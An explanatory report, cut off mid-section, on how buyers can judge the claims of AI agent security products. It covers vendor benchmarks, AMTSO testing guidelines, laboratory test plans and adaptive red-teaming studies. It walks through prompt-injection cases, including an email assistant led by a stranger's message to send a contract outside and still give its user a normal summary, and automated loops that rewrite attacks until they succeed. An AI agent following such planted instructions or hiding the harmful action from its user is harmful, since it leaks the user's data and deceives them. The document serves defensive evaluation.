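# How buyers can check the claims of AI agent security products

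## What agent security products claim and why buyers cannot easily check

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model uses tools, reads outside content and takes actions for a user. Agents answer mail, query databases, change code and operate browsers, usually with the permissions of the person or company they work for. Companies sell agent security products, under names like guardrail, AI firewall and injection detector, to detect, block or limit attacks on agents. In November 2026 a market directory, Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, listed 17 of these products, five of which were fully open source or had an open-source edition. All 17 entries were labelled "Lab: pending". Buyers who want to know which products work have to rely mostly on the sellers' own figures.

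### How an attack reaches an agent

A simple chatbot turns one prompt into one answer, while an agent runs in a loop. According to the monitoring company Datadog, the agent merges new input with what it already holds in memory, builds a prompt from that material and its standing instructions, and then either queries the model or calls a tool. It repeats these steps until it has a final answer for the user. Everything the agent collects along the way reaches the same model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from anyone else's.

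Prompt injection is an attempt to steer an agent through instructions placed in what it reads. The attacker either types the instructions into the conversation (direct injection) or puts them in content that the agent retrieves, such as a web page or a document (indirect injection). *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) gives the example of a résumé containing an instruction, invisible to human readers, for a screening system to pick that candidate. A recruiter can trigger this attack through normal use of the system.

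Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's mail and answer the routine items. One message, from a stranger, contains instructions for the assistant to find the latest contract in the mailbox and send it to an outside address. If the model follows them, the assistant sends the contract and then gives its user the requested summary. Lakera's *AI Agent Security Evaluation*, a guide for buyers from a vendor that now belongs to the security company Check Point, lists three conditions that are dangerous in combination, all of which an email assistant needs to do its job: access to confidential data, exposure to untrusted content and communication with the outside.

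### Where a product can step in

An input filter scans what the user types, which helps when the user is the attacker. Here the user typed a harmless request, so the filter has nothing to find.

Another check can run earlier, at tool registration, when a developer connects the mailbox to the agent. The agent then receives a description of the tool, which the model also reads. Lakera's *AI Agent Security Overview* says its product screens tool descriptions. This would help against a dishonest toolmaker, but the maker of the mail tool in the example is honest.

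The first real chance to catch an attack in a stranger's message comes when the agent retrieves it, because a detector can scan the content before the model reads it. Microsoft calls these "document attacks" and treats them as a separate class from attacks in the user's own prompt. A detector can catch these attacks well and still raise many false alarms. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a test published on the Mozilla.ai blog, a detector from the company Deepset flagged every injected email, but more than a third of everything it flagged was harmless.

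If the detector misses the message, a control on the tool call can still stop the theft without recognising the injection. For example, a rule that the assistant needs approval to send attachments outside the company works however the attacker words the message. Microsoft has specified a control of this type, in which a policy engine receives a record of the session (earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data, approvals) and returns a verdict. However, somebody has to write the approval rule, and it will also delay attachments that the user wanted to send.

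An output filter runs last and scans the answer that goes back to the user, which in this case is the summary. The contract left through the mail tool, so the filter would detect nothing wrong.

A product's settings, as well as its design, determine whether it covers the right point. In Microsoft's Foundry platform, the guardrail checks on tool calls and tool responses are still in preview, and a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model. If a developer turns on scanning only for user input and final output, the guardrails run but don't protect the path that the poisoned message takes.

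### What the percentages mean

The detection rate, which researchers call recall, is the share of attacks that a product flags or blocks. A false positive is legitimate content or activity that the product treats as an attack, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it treats as attacks. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the harmful outcome.

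The attack success rate depends on both the product and the model, because the model may refuse a harmful step that the product failed to catch. If the product misses a share *m* of attacks and the model carries out a share *c* of those that reach it, the attack success rate is *m* × *c*. Suppose the product catches 90% of attacks and the model refuses 90% of the rest. Then 1% of attacks succeed. Without the product, about 10% would succeed, assuming the model refuses missed and caught attacks equally often. If a test reports only the 1%, the model's refusals make the product look more effective than it is.

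Detection rates also mean little without false positive rates, since most of what an agent reads is legitimate. Suppose the email assistant handles 10,000 messages a day and ten are attacks. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages would raise about 110 alarms a day, and about 100 of them would be false.

Vendors vary a lot in how much they disclose about their products' accuracy. CrowdStrike claims 99% "detection efficacy of prompt attacks" on its *Falcon Guardian* product page and attributes the number to internal benchmark testing in a footnote. It gives no false positive rate beside that number. Lakera promises "market-leading accuracy with minimal false positives" and tells buyers to expect a false positive rate of about 0.1% on their own production data.

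NeuralTrust, which sells guardrail models, discloses far more. It reports 99.8% detection of indirect injections at a 0.6% false positive rate, measured only in English and on a held-out part of the same collection it trained the model on. Such a test shows that the model learned its collection, but it is weak evidence about attacks from anywhere else. Even within the collection, detection fell to 81% on injections in pages that a browser agent reads (53 examples).

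### When vendors run the comparison

A comparison with competitors seems more useful, because every product is tested on the same material. In April 2026 the Beijing company Caizhi Tech, which makes DKnownAI Guard, published one. For *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 1,018 entries from eight public datasets of malicious prompts and relabelled each by hand, marking 852 as harmful and 166 as harmless. They then tested DKnownAI Guard and products from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Lakera on all the entries. DKnownAI Guard came first on both measures, blocking 96.5% of the harmful entries and passing 90.4% of the harmless ones (the "true negative rate", or 100% minus the false positive rate).

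DKnownAI Guard correctly classified 822 harmful entries, against 812 for Lakera. If the results are treated as independent samples, that gap of 1.2 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points either way. Because the products faced the same entries, an item-by-item comparison might show whether the difference is due to chance, but Li and colleagues give only totals. On harmless entries, DKnownAI Guard beat AWS by 150 to 149. The company that makes DKnownAI Guard supplied the labels, and one label decided differently could erase that lead.

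The settings were not equivalent either. Li and colleagues counted a Lakera alarm only at its two highest confidence levels, but counted an Azure alarm on harmful content at any severity above zero. They also did not run an agent. Their introduction describes poisoned web pages and tool abuse, but the results pool those attacks with requests for hate speech and pornography, so someone buying protection for an email assistant cannot get a separate rate for poisoned messages. The gaps to AWS and Azure (9 and 13 points) are too large to be chance and are real for this sample and these settings, but the results do not establish the ranking at the top.

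In the same test, Lakera's false positive rate was 12.7%, more than a hundred times the rate Lakera tells buyers to expect. Both numbers could be right. The test's harmless entries came from collections of malicious prompts, so they were borderline cases, whereas most production traffic is ordinary.

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* is a less self-serving case. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products but did not include them in the tests. The tests, completed before 10 March 2025, compared the built-in guardrails of three cloud platforms. Unit 42 used the same model on each platform and set every filter to its strictest level. It ran 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) that had worked before.

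| Platform | Attacks blocked at input (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked at input (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 114 (92%) | 131 (13.1%) |

Platform 3 had the highest detection rate, but few buyers should want it at these settings. It caught two more attacks than Platform 2 and blocked 125 more harmless prompts, many of them mathematics questions. The comparison helps buyers interpret detection scores, but they cannot use it to choose a product because Unit 42 withheld the platforms' names to remain impartial.

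The study also shows how much of the protection can come from the model. With the input filters off, the model itself refused 109 of the 123 prompts, so about 11% of the attacks would have succeeded without any guardrail. That left the output filters only 14 harmful answers to catch, and they caught between 8 and 13 of them. The tests used chat prompts with no tools, so the results don't carry over directly to the email assistant. For Platform 1, Unit 42 also reports 65 attacks blocked and 51 missed, which leaves seven of the 123 unexplained.

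Other vendors, including Alice and NeuralTrust, have published rankings that put their own products first. NeuralTrust reported in July 2026 that its product detected 92% of jailbreaks, compared with 74% for AWS and 33% for Azure. The company concedes a "home-field advantage" because it built the test around its own attack categories. It says it compared the products at matched false positive rates, but by its own figures NeuralTrust blocked 2.3% of the 10,800 harmless prompts, or about 250, while AWS and Azure blocked almost none. If either competitor had a more sensitive setting available, using it might have closed part of the detection gap.

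Detection rates for the same product differ widely from one test to the next:

| Test | Azure | AWS | Lakera | Tester's own product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palit and Woods, 2025 | 36–48% | not tested | 50–71% | none |
| Li and colleagues, April 2026 | 84% | 87% | 95% | 96.5% |
| NeuralTrust, July 2026 | 33% | 74% | not tested | 92% |

Some of the spread has innocent causes. The products changed between tests, the attacks differed, and Li and colleagues counted Azure's harmful-content filter along with its injection detector. But a salesperson could quote either 84% or 33% for Azure and cite a source. Tests by outsiders also sometimes disagree. Palit and Woods rated the open-source LLM Guard among the best tools overall, while *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, found that LLM Guard passed every prompt as harmless.

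Outsiders also depend on vendors for access to their tools. Palit and Woods, who work at the University of Edinburgh and had no product to sell, identified nine proprietary tools but could test only four because the other providers did not respond.

### Why a better product may not earn a higher price

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses used cars to work out economists' standard account of markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car could be sold at a price that benefits both. At a price *p* (up to 2), only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, which buyers value at 0.75*p*. Buyers will not pay *p* for that, whatever *p* is, so no cars are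 sold.

In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson applied the argument to security products in *Why Information Security is Hard*. The paper uses a milder version, with 100 good cars worth $3,000 and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart offer $2,000, so owners of good cars withdraw and the price falls to $1,000. The equivalent of a good car is a guardrail that catches more attacks because its vendor funded costly research. If customers see "99%" on every product page, that research brings in no extra revenue, and a rival that spends the money on marketing does better.

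Akerlof also described institutions that counteract the problem, such as guarantees, brand names and licensing. Brands work because disappointed customers stop buying. This mechanism is weak for agent security products, because a missed attack raises no alarm and the customer may never connect a leaked contract with the product that let the attack through. Anderson adds that managers often buy from big names even when they know the product is poor, because doing so protects their jobs. He also doubted evaluations that the vendor pays for, as in today's commissioned tests, because vendors shop around for the most lenient evaluator.

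Akerlof's model assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, as a used-car dealer knows which cars are bad. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation*, a 2010 post on the Financial Cryptography blog, argues that security sellers are as ill-informed as their customers, and proposes "the Market for Silver Bullets" as a better name for the market. A guardrail vendor knows how its product does on the attacks it has collected, which is what NeuralTrust's 99.8% measures, but it may not know how the product does on others. The post probably describes part of this market better than Akerlof's model does, and that makes the buyer's position worse. Buyers could learn what vendors know by demanding a guarantee and seeing who refused, but if vendors don't know either, someone has to measure how well the products work.

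People disagree about who should check these products' claims and how. Some want independent laboratories to test many products under the same conditions and publish the results side by side, as antivirus laboratories do with guidelines from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. Others say a score means nothing unless the attackers in the test study each defence and revise their attacks until they get through or give up. A third group would rely on certificates, audits and insurance, so that an accountable party vouches for the product or pays when it fails. A fourth group thinks only a trial in the buyer's own deployment, with its agents, data and settings, can show whether a product works there.

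## The case for comparative tests by independent laboratories

Buyers of antivirus software once had a similar problem, because every vendor could quote a detection rate from its own malware collection. Outside laboratories and shared rules made those claims easier to compare, and supporters of comparative testing think the same approach can work for products that protect agents.

The best evidence for comparative tests is the spread in the existing figures, such as the 33% and 84% for Azure. If one laboratory tests every product against the same attacks, on the same agent and in the same few weeks, it can rule out most of the innocent explanations for such gaps. An independent laboratory also has no product of its own to favor.

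Cost is another reason. Suppose a laboratory tests 18 products on 32 scenarios and repeats each scenario 20 times, because agents behave differently from run to run. That takes 11,520 runs. The laboratory also needs baseline runs, with the security product switched off, to show that each attack works when nothing stops it. Running each scenario 20 times before the main test and 20 times after it adds 1,280 runs, and the same baseline serves all 18 products. Few buyers could afford this for a single purchase, but one laboratory can do it for all of them. If the scores were public, a vendor that paid for better detection would also have a result that rivals couldn't copy onto their own product pages.

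### From scanning files to running attacks

Early antivirus tests were simple. A tester had each product scan the same collection of malicious files and reported the share that each one recognised. Anyone who had the collection could repeat the test.

However, a scan tests only one part of a product. Vendors had begun to add components that block malicious websites, look up unknown files in an online database or watch running programs for suspicious behaviour. A product that ignored a file on the disk but stopped it as soon as it ran lost a point, even though it had protected the user. Some files in the collections no longer worked, so products also lost points for ignoring harmless files.

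Security vendors and testers founded AMTSO in 2008 to agree on better methods. *Documents*, AMTSO's list of its publications, gives a rough chronology, starting in 2008 with advice on dynamic testing, in which the tester runs malware on a computer that has the product installed and watches what happens. Advice on validating samples (checking that the malware is real and works) followed in 2009, and guidelines on false positives and on testing whole products followed in 2010. A whole-product test begins where a user would meet the threat, for instance on a malicious web page, with all the product's components switched on. The product earns credit if it stops the attack at any stage before it does harm.

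Many guardrail comparisons resemble the old file scans. Li and colleagues, for example, only recorded which texts each product flagged. A control that never lets the email assistant send a contract to a stranger would have caught none of the harmful texts in that test, even though it stops the theft.

### What testers have to disclose

Even with better methods, a tester can hide who paid or pick attacks after seeing which ones suit a sponsor. AMTSO's Testing Protocol Standard (2018) covers the tester's conduct. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) shows how one laboratory applies the Standard to a comparison of AI security products. SecureIQLab published this plan before testing and signed commitments to give public notice of the test on AMTSO's website, to treat all products equally, and to disclose its funding, any material conflicts of interest and any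 known imbalance in the design. It may charge for participation, but it may not charge a vendor an extra fee for being a test subject under the Standard.

After a test, AMTSO collects comments and then issues a report on whether the tester complied. These reports are routine for conventional security products. In its newsletter of 4 September, AMTSO (2026) listed ten from the previous five weeks, covering tests by seven laboratories.

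The Standard makes a test easier to criticise, because everyone can compare the results with the plan, but it doesn't ensure that the test is good. A laboratory could announce 32 poorly chosen attacks, run them as announced and still comply fully with the Standard. AMTSO also has vendors among its members, which has led to disputes over its independence.

### Rules for testing agent products

AMTSO relies on guidelines for the content of a test. Its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) appeared as a draft dated 18 June. Of the 14 contributors, seven work for testing organisations and six for vendors. AMTSO (2026) invited public comments until 20 July and adopted the guidelines on 2 September, so details of the draft may have changed.

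The whole-product idea carries over almost unchanged. AMTSO tells testers to look at the protection a user gets and to ignore how the vendor achieves it. A product can earn full credit for blocking a dangerous tool call even if it missed the injection that caused the call. The draft sorts attacks into five groups, in order of importance:

1. instructions that arrive through the user's own input
2. instructions in content that the agent retrieves
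3. malicious tools and extensions
4. harmful outbound actions, such as sending data to a stranger
5. attacks that persist in the agent's memory or spread to other agents

AMTSO thinks tests of memory attacks may have to remain supplementary until its members agree on a common baseline.

Attacks on agents are also less repeatable than the malware used in antivirus tests. Working malware infects an unprotected computer almost every time, but a model may refuse a working injection on one run and follow it on the next. Several of AMTSO's rules are meant to keep the model's refusals out of the product's score.

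### One attack under these rules

Take the email assistant and the stranger's message about the contract again. The figures in this example are invented.

The tester first builds a safe copy of the situation, with a fake contract that contains a unique marker and an outside mailbox that the tester controls. AMTSO asks for synthetic data and controlled infrastructure mainly for safety, but they also give the tester better evidence. If the marker turns up in the mailbox, the theft succeeded, whatever the product's log shows. The tester also records the model and its version, the assistant's tools and permissions, and the product's settings.

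The tester next does baseline runs with the product switched off. The assistant first has to complete an ordinary request, to show that the set-up works. Then the tester runs the attack 20 times. The contract reaches the outside mailbox in 16 runs, and the model declines in the other four. This makes the attack a valid test case. If the contract had never reached that mailbox, the tester could not fairly count the attack as one that a product missed.

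The tester now switches the product on and runs the attack another 20 times. Between runs, the tester clears the assistant's conversation and memory, restores the mailbox and deletes any approvals that the user gave. Without this reset, an approval from the third run could let the contract out in the fourth. Each run ends in one of AMTSO's six outcome categories:

| Outcome | What happens in the example | Runs |
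|---|---|---|
| Prevented | The product removes the message before the model reads it (9 runs) or blocks the outgoing mail (4 runs) | 13 |
| Detected but not prevented | The product raises an alert, but the contract still leaves | 1 |
| Model refusal | The model declines, and the product does nothing | 2 |
| Model recognition | The model remarks that the message looks suspicious, but the contract still leaves | 1 |
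| Missed or successful attack | The contract leaves, and the product raises no alert | 2 |
| Inconclusive | The test mailbox fails, so the tester cannot tell | 1 |

Afterwards the tester switches the product off again and repeats the baseline runs. If the contract leaks in 15 of 20 runs, little has changed. If it leaks in only two, the provider may have updated the model during the test, and the tester can no longer tell how much of the protection came from the product. AMTSO's draft calls for baseline runs before the test and describes a second set afterwards only as "a stronger approach".

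Of the 19 conclusive runs, 15 (79%) ended without a theft. A marketing department would quote that figure, but it includes two runs in which the model refused by itself. The product prevented the theft in 13 runs (68%). With only 19 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 85%. AMTSO leaves the number of repetitions to the tester, but asks for the full distribution of outcomes and a margin of error where variation between runs matters.

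Testers also check for false positives alongside the attacks. For example, the user might ask the assistant to send the same contract to the company's outside lawyers, which the product should allow. AMTSO wants testers to report wrongly blocked requests separately, so that a high detection score cannot hide them. It also wants testers to distinguish automatic blocking from requests for the user's approval. An approval request can count as prevention, but testers should report whether the request gives a reasonable user enough information to decide. A box that reads "Send attachment?" would protect fewer people than one that shows the contract's name and the stranger's address.

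### Measuring the product's own effect

AMTSO's rule on refusals has an awkward side effect, because it treats products differently according to where they act. Suppose the model refuses 20% of the attacks that reach it. One product scans incoming mail and catches 90% of attacks. Another checks outgoing mail and catches 90% of attempted thefts. If refusals are equally common among attacks of every kind, the outcomes are:

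| Outcome | Scans incoming mail | Checks outgoing mail |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented by the product | 90% | 72% |
| Model refusal | 2% | 20% |
| Contract leaves | 8% | 8% |

Customers lose the same number of contracts with either product, but the scanner on incoming mail has a much higher prevention rate. Its rate includes attacks that the model would have refused anyway, whereas the outgoing check can only block attacks that the model tries to carry out. Ranking products by prevention rate would therefore violate AMTSO's principle that equivalent protection should not score differently.

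The baseline runs offer a way out. Without any product, 80% of these attacks succeed, and with either product 8% do. Both products therefore cut successful attacks by 90%:

reduction = 1 − (attack success rate with the product ÷ attack success rate without it)

If *m* is again the share of attacks the product misses and *c* is the share the model carries out, the formula gives 1 − *mc*/*c*, or 1 − *m*, so the model's contribution cancels out. In the 20-run example, successes fell from 80% to 21% (4 of 19), a reduction of 74%. AMTSO does not ask for this figure, but a tester who follows its guidelines will have the data to compute it.

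It would probably also be more useful than an attack success rate to a buyer whose model differs from the laboratory's. AMTSO warns that results may not carry over from one model to another. This is a serious objection to any central test, since a laboratory can try only a few of the possible combinations of model, agent software and tools. For a detector that scans incoming text, *m* depends mostly on the text, so it has a fair chance of carrying over to another model. It is less likely to carry over for a control on tool calls, because another model may attempt the theft differently.

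The measurement gets harder as models get better at resisting attacks. If a model carries out an attack only 10% of the time, a product that does nothing has a 12% chance of getting through 20 runs without a theft. To bring that chance below 5%, the tester needs 29 runs of each attack, or 299 if the model carries out the attack only 1% of the time. An incoming-mail scanner's logs can help because they record what it caught whether or not the model would have complied, but an outgoing check has nothing to catch until the model attempts the theft.

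A tester could instead use a synthetic agent that follows every injected instruction. AMTSO accepts synthetic agents if the report explains which behaviour was real and which was simulated. The test is less realistic, because such an agent may not attempt the theft the way a deployed assistant would. This seems acceptable for comparing products, as long as nobody presents the result as the risk a customer faces.

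### The first two test plans

SecureIQLab's plan came out in March 2026, three months before AMTSO's draft. It lists 18 candidate products, including Lakera and products from Palo Alto Networks, Google and Cloudflare. Amazon, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and NeuralTrust are not on the list. The test has 32 scenarios:

- eight on what goes into the model
- 13 on what comes out of it
- three on the stored documents that an application retrieves
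- eight harmless ones, to measure false positives

SecureIQLab runs each scenario several times and combines automated scripts with manual attacks. It also separately scores how easy each product is to deploy and manage.

SecureIQLab runs every product with its vendor's recommended default settings and turns on all the relevant protections that are generally available. This avoids the hand-picked alarm thresholds in Li and colleagues' comparison, but it does not make the products equally sensitive. If one vendor's defaults are cautious and another's are permissive, the test partly compares those choices. Buyers could still see the trade-off between detection and false positives if the report shows the two results side by side.

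The harmless scenarios are deliberately difficult. They include training material that discusses prompt injection, order numbers that resemble passwords and 16-digit numbers that aren't payment cards. As in Li and colleagues' test, buyers can learn little from such borderline cases about the false positive rate in daily use.

The plan only partly covers agents. SecureIQLab excludes standalone agent firewalls and firewalls for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. The product being tested sits between the application and the model, and inspects the prompt, any retrieved material and the model's response. One scenario tests whether the product stops unsafe use of plugins, but SecureIQLab states that it is not evaluating full agent systems. By a rough count, four of the 24 attack scenarios are directly relevant to the poisoned email. Others concern oversized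 prompts or invented academic citations, which matter to some buyers but have little to do with a stolen contract. Someone choosing protection for an email assistant would need separate results for the four relevant scenarios.

The scoring also needs care, because two products can get the same score even if more attacks succeed against one of them. SecureIQLab gives 100% if the product blocks and logs a threat, 75% if it blocks without logging, 25% if it logs without blocking and 0% if it does neither. It then weights the scenarios by risk, although the plan does not list the weights. A product that blocks and logs half of all attacks and misses the rest would score 50%. A product that blocks and logs a third of attacks and only logs the others would also score 50%, even though two-thirds of the attacks succeed. AMTSO's guidelines avoid this by counting prevention and detection separately.

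More seriously, the plan includes no rule for handling model refusals and no runs with the product switched off. If the model refuses an attack and the product logs nothing, the tester sees a failed attack and an empty log, which looks like the outcome worth 75%. If a laboratory scored refusals at 75% and the model refused as often as in Unit 42's tests (109 of 123 attacks), a product that did nothing would score about 66%. SecureIQLab may well separate refusals in practice, and one of its staff contributed to AMTSO's guidelines, but a buyer would need to see refusals separated in the final report before relying on the scores.

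The plan's rules on withdrawal are stricter than anything in the vendors' own comparisons. A vendor can ask to leave only if the product is out of scope or not generally available, or if SecureIQLab decides that publication would not serve the public interest. A product that leaves after testing still appears in the results, as "Tested, not published". Vendors have two weeks to dispute their results, and SecureIQLab repeats tests only where it confirms a configuration error. If SecureIQLab follows these rules, a vendor will find it hard to withdraw a poor result without readers noticing. The company describes the test as independently funded, though it will sell vendors the right to use results in marketing.

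NSS Labs, a company known for its firewall tests, takes a different approach. In April 2026 NSS Labs (2026) announced a method for testing "AI Protection Systems", developed with the test-equipment maker Keysight. It has eight dimensions:

- resistance to prompt injection
- prevention of data theft
- resilience of the system
- accuracy of policy enforcement
- security of agents and their tool calls
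- logging and auditability
- performance and scalability
- integration with different models

NSS Labs gives a slightly different list in its summary of the method, with harmful output and evasion techniques in place of data theft and integration. Both lists include agents and tool calls, so the method comes closer to what the buyer of an email assistant needs than SecureIQLab's does.

NSS Labs promises hundreds of thousands of attack variations and does not show vendors all the test cases in advance. But a detector that misses one disguised version of an attack will probably miss many similar versions, so a buyer learns much less from 100,000 variations of a few dozen ideas than from 100,000 unrelated attacks. A useful report would give results for each underlying idea.

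The company also tests each product on the features its vendor publicly documents, because it expects no product to cover all eight dimensions. It does not intend to name a single winner. AMTSO likewise asks testers to match each test to the vendor's claims. This approach is fair to specialised products, and buyers may want to combine several of them. But it weakens the comparison, since a vendor that claims little faces an easier test. Buyers would need to see which features were not tested as clearly as they see the scores.

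Neither laboratory seems to have published results by early December 2026. SecureIQLab had planned to publish its AI test results on 20 July, but the ten compliance reports that AMTSO listed in September did not include one for that test. Delays are not unusual in security testing, and in July AMTSO (2026) was waiting for a backlog of overdue tests of all kinds.

If agent products follow the same schedule as sandboxes, which are closed environments for running suspicious files, buyers would get the first test results under AMTSO's new guidelines in about January 2028. AMTSO adopted a framework for evaluating sandboxes in March 2025, and Venak Security's public test based on it came out about 16 months later, in July 2026. The wait may be shorter for scam protection, because AMTSO adopted guidelines in May 2026 and wrote in September that it expected the first tests soon.

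## The case for testing only with attackers who adapt

SecureIQLab plans to run the same 32 scenarios against every product in its test. A fixed test set like this makes products easy to compare, but some security researchers think it measures the wrong thing, because a real attacker doesn't stop when the first attempt fails.

Suppose the email assistant's guardrail blocks the stranger's message about the contract. The stranger can reword the message and send it again with almost no effort. They can also buy the same guardrail, set up a similar assistant and practise on it until they find a version that works, then send only that version to the target. An attack is called adaptive when the attacker revises it in response to how the defence behaves. A fixed test set contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of, often ones that vendors have had months to study. A product could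 catch 99% of them and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

### How scores change when attackers adapt

The best-known evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

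The automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes candidate attacks, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best candidates to write the next batch. For each defence, the team picked the method that seemed most likely to beat it and set no tight limit on computing power. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked by hand. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

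The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had seen a similar jump in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces in which agents do office tasks. CAISI staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute used some of the tasks to write new attacks for one model, then measured the attacks' success on tasks they had held back.

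| Defence or model | Success of existing attacks | Success of attacks made for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 11% | 81% |
| Spotlighting (Nasr and colleagues) | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (Nasr and colleagues) | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign (Nasr and colleagues) | 2% | 96% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt to keep the model on the user's task, and MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injections. CAISI wrote its attacks for one simulated workplace, and they also worked in three others. This suggests an attacker could practise on a rough copy of an email assistant and still succeed against the real one.

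The detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked are closer to what companies sell. The automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against detectors from Protect AI, Meta and Google, and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. Google's Model Armor was the only proprietary product of the four, so the study is weak evidence about commercial guardrails in general. The search also received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which an outside attacker might not get from a hosted service.

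Hiding a defence's details from attackers may not help much, though. MELON relies partly on a secret prompt, but the search still succeeded against it 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office text, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector strict enough to flag them would raise many more false alarms.

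Fixed attacks also become less effective against newer models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, one known technique succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against the later GPT-5.6 Sol. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tried jailbreaks on two of Anthropic's models. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that a second AI model rewrote after each refusal, usually within one or two rewrites. Fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts per model, so a tester who used only the templates would have concluded that both models were nearly impossible to jailbreak.

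### What attack competitions add

People still find attacks that programs miss. On a subset of the test scenarios in Nasr and colleagues' study, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively broke every scenario.

The security company Gray Swan ran a larger competition with AI developers and the British and American government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. The contestants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total, and succeeded against every model at least once. Success rates ranged from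 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so the attackers weren't obviously running out of ideas when the contest closed. Attacking was also cheap. The $40,000 prize pool came to less than $5 per successful attack, although the organisers had other costs.

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US institute CAISI, reports that the models differed sharply in robustness. It also notes that attacks developed against the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones, while the reverse was much less common. Adaptive testing can evidently rank models as well as break them. Nobody has yet published results from a contest of this size with competing security products protecting the agents, so buyers have to infer how well products work from the results on models.

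### Success over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100). A detection rate that seems excellent for a single message can therefore provide poor protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

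Real attempts are not independent, however, and the measured curves are flatter than the formula predicts. Some developers now publish attack success rates by number of attempts in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, CAISI's 2025 experiment and figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

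| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The gap arises mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. An average of 2% could mean that each attempt has a 2% chance of success in every scenario, in which case 100 attempts at each would break about 87% of them. It could also mean that attacks always succeed in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, in which case 100 attempts at each would still break only 2%. A buyer who sees only the average can't tell which case applies.

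For this reason, it is also useful to report the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. In Anthropic's coding test, an automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that number would have been about 27. When Anthropic switched on probes that scan incoming content for injections, much as a detector product would, the success rate fell to 0.18% and the number of scenarios with a success fell to four.

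The two numbers can move in opposite directions. With the same probes, the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. That may well be chance, but a reader given only one of the numbers would see either a small improvement or a deterioration.

Results for one model can also differ widely between settings. VentureBeat reported that 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a constrained coding environment. When the agent operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards.

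Most of these measurements still understate the effect of adaptation. Gray Swan's attacker had practised on the same 40 coding scenarios, but against earlier models, and Anthropic then reused those attacks on the new models. When an attacker learns from each failure against the actual target, *p* rises, and the attacker can succeed more often than the independence formula predicts, as well as less often.

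### Zero successes in 720 runs

A case from August 2026 shows what can happen when a test uses attacks prepared against a different target. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that makes most approval decisions for the user. Probes scan the content the agent reads, and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

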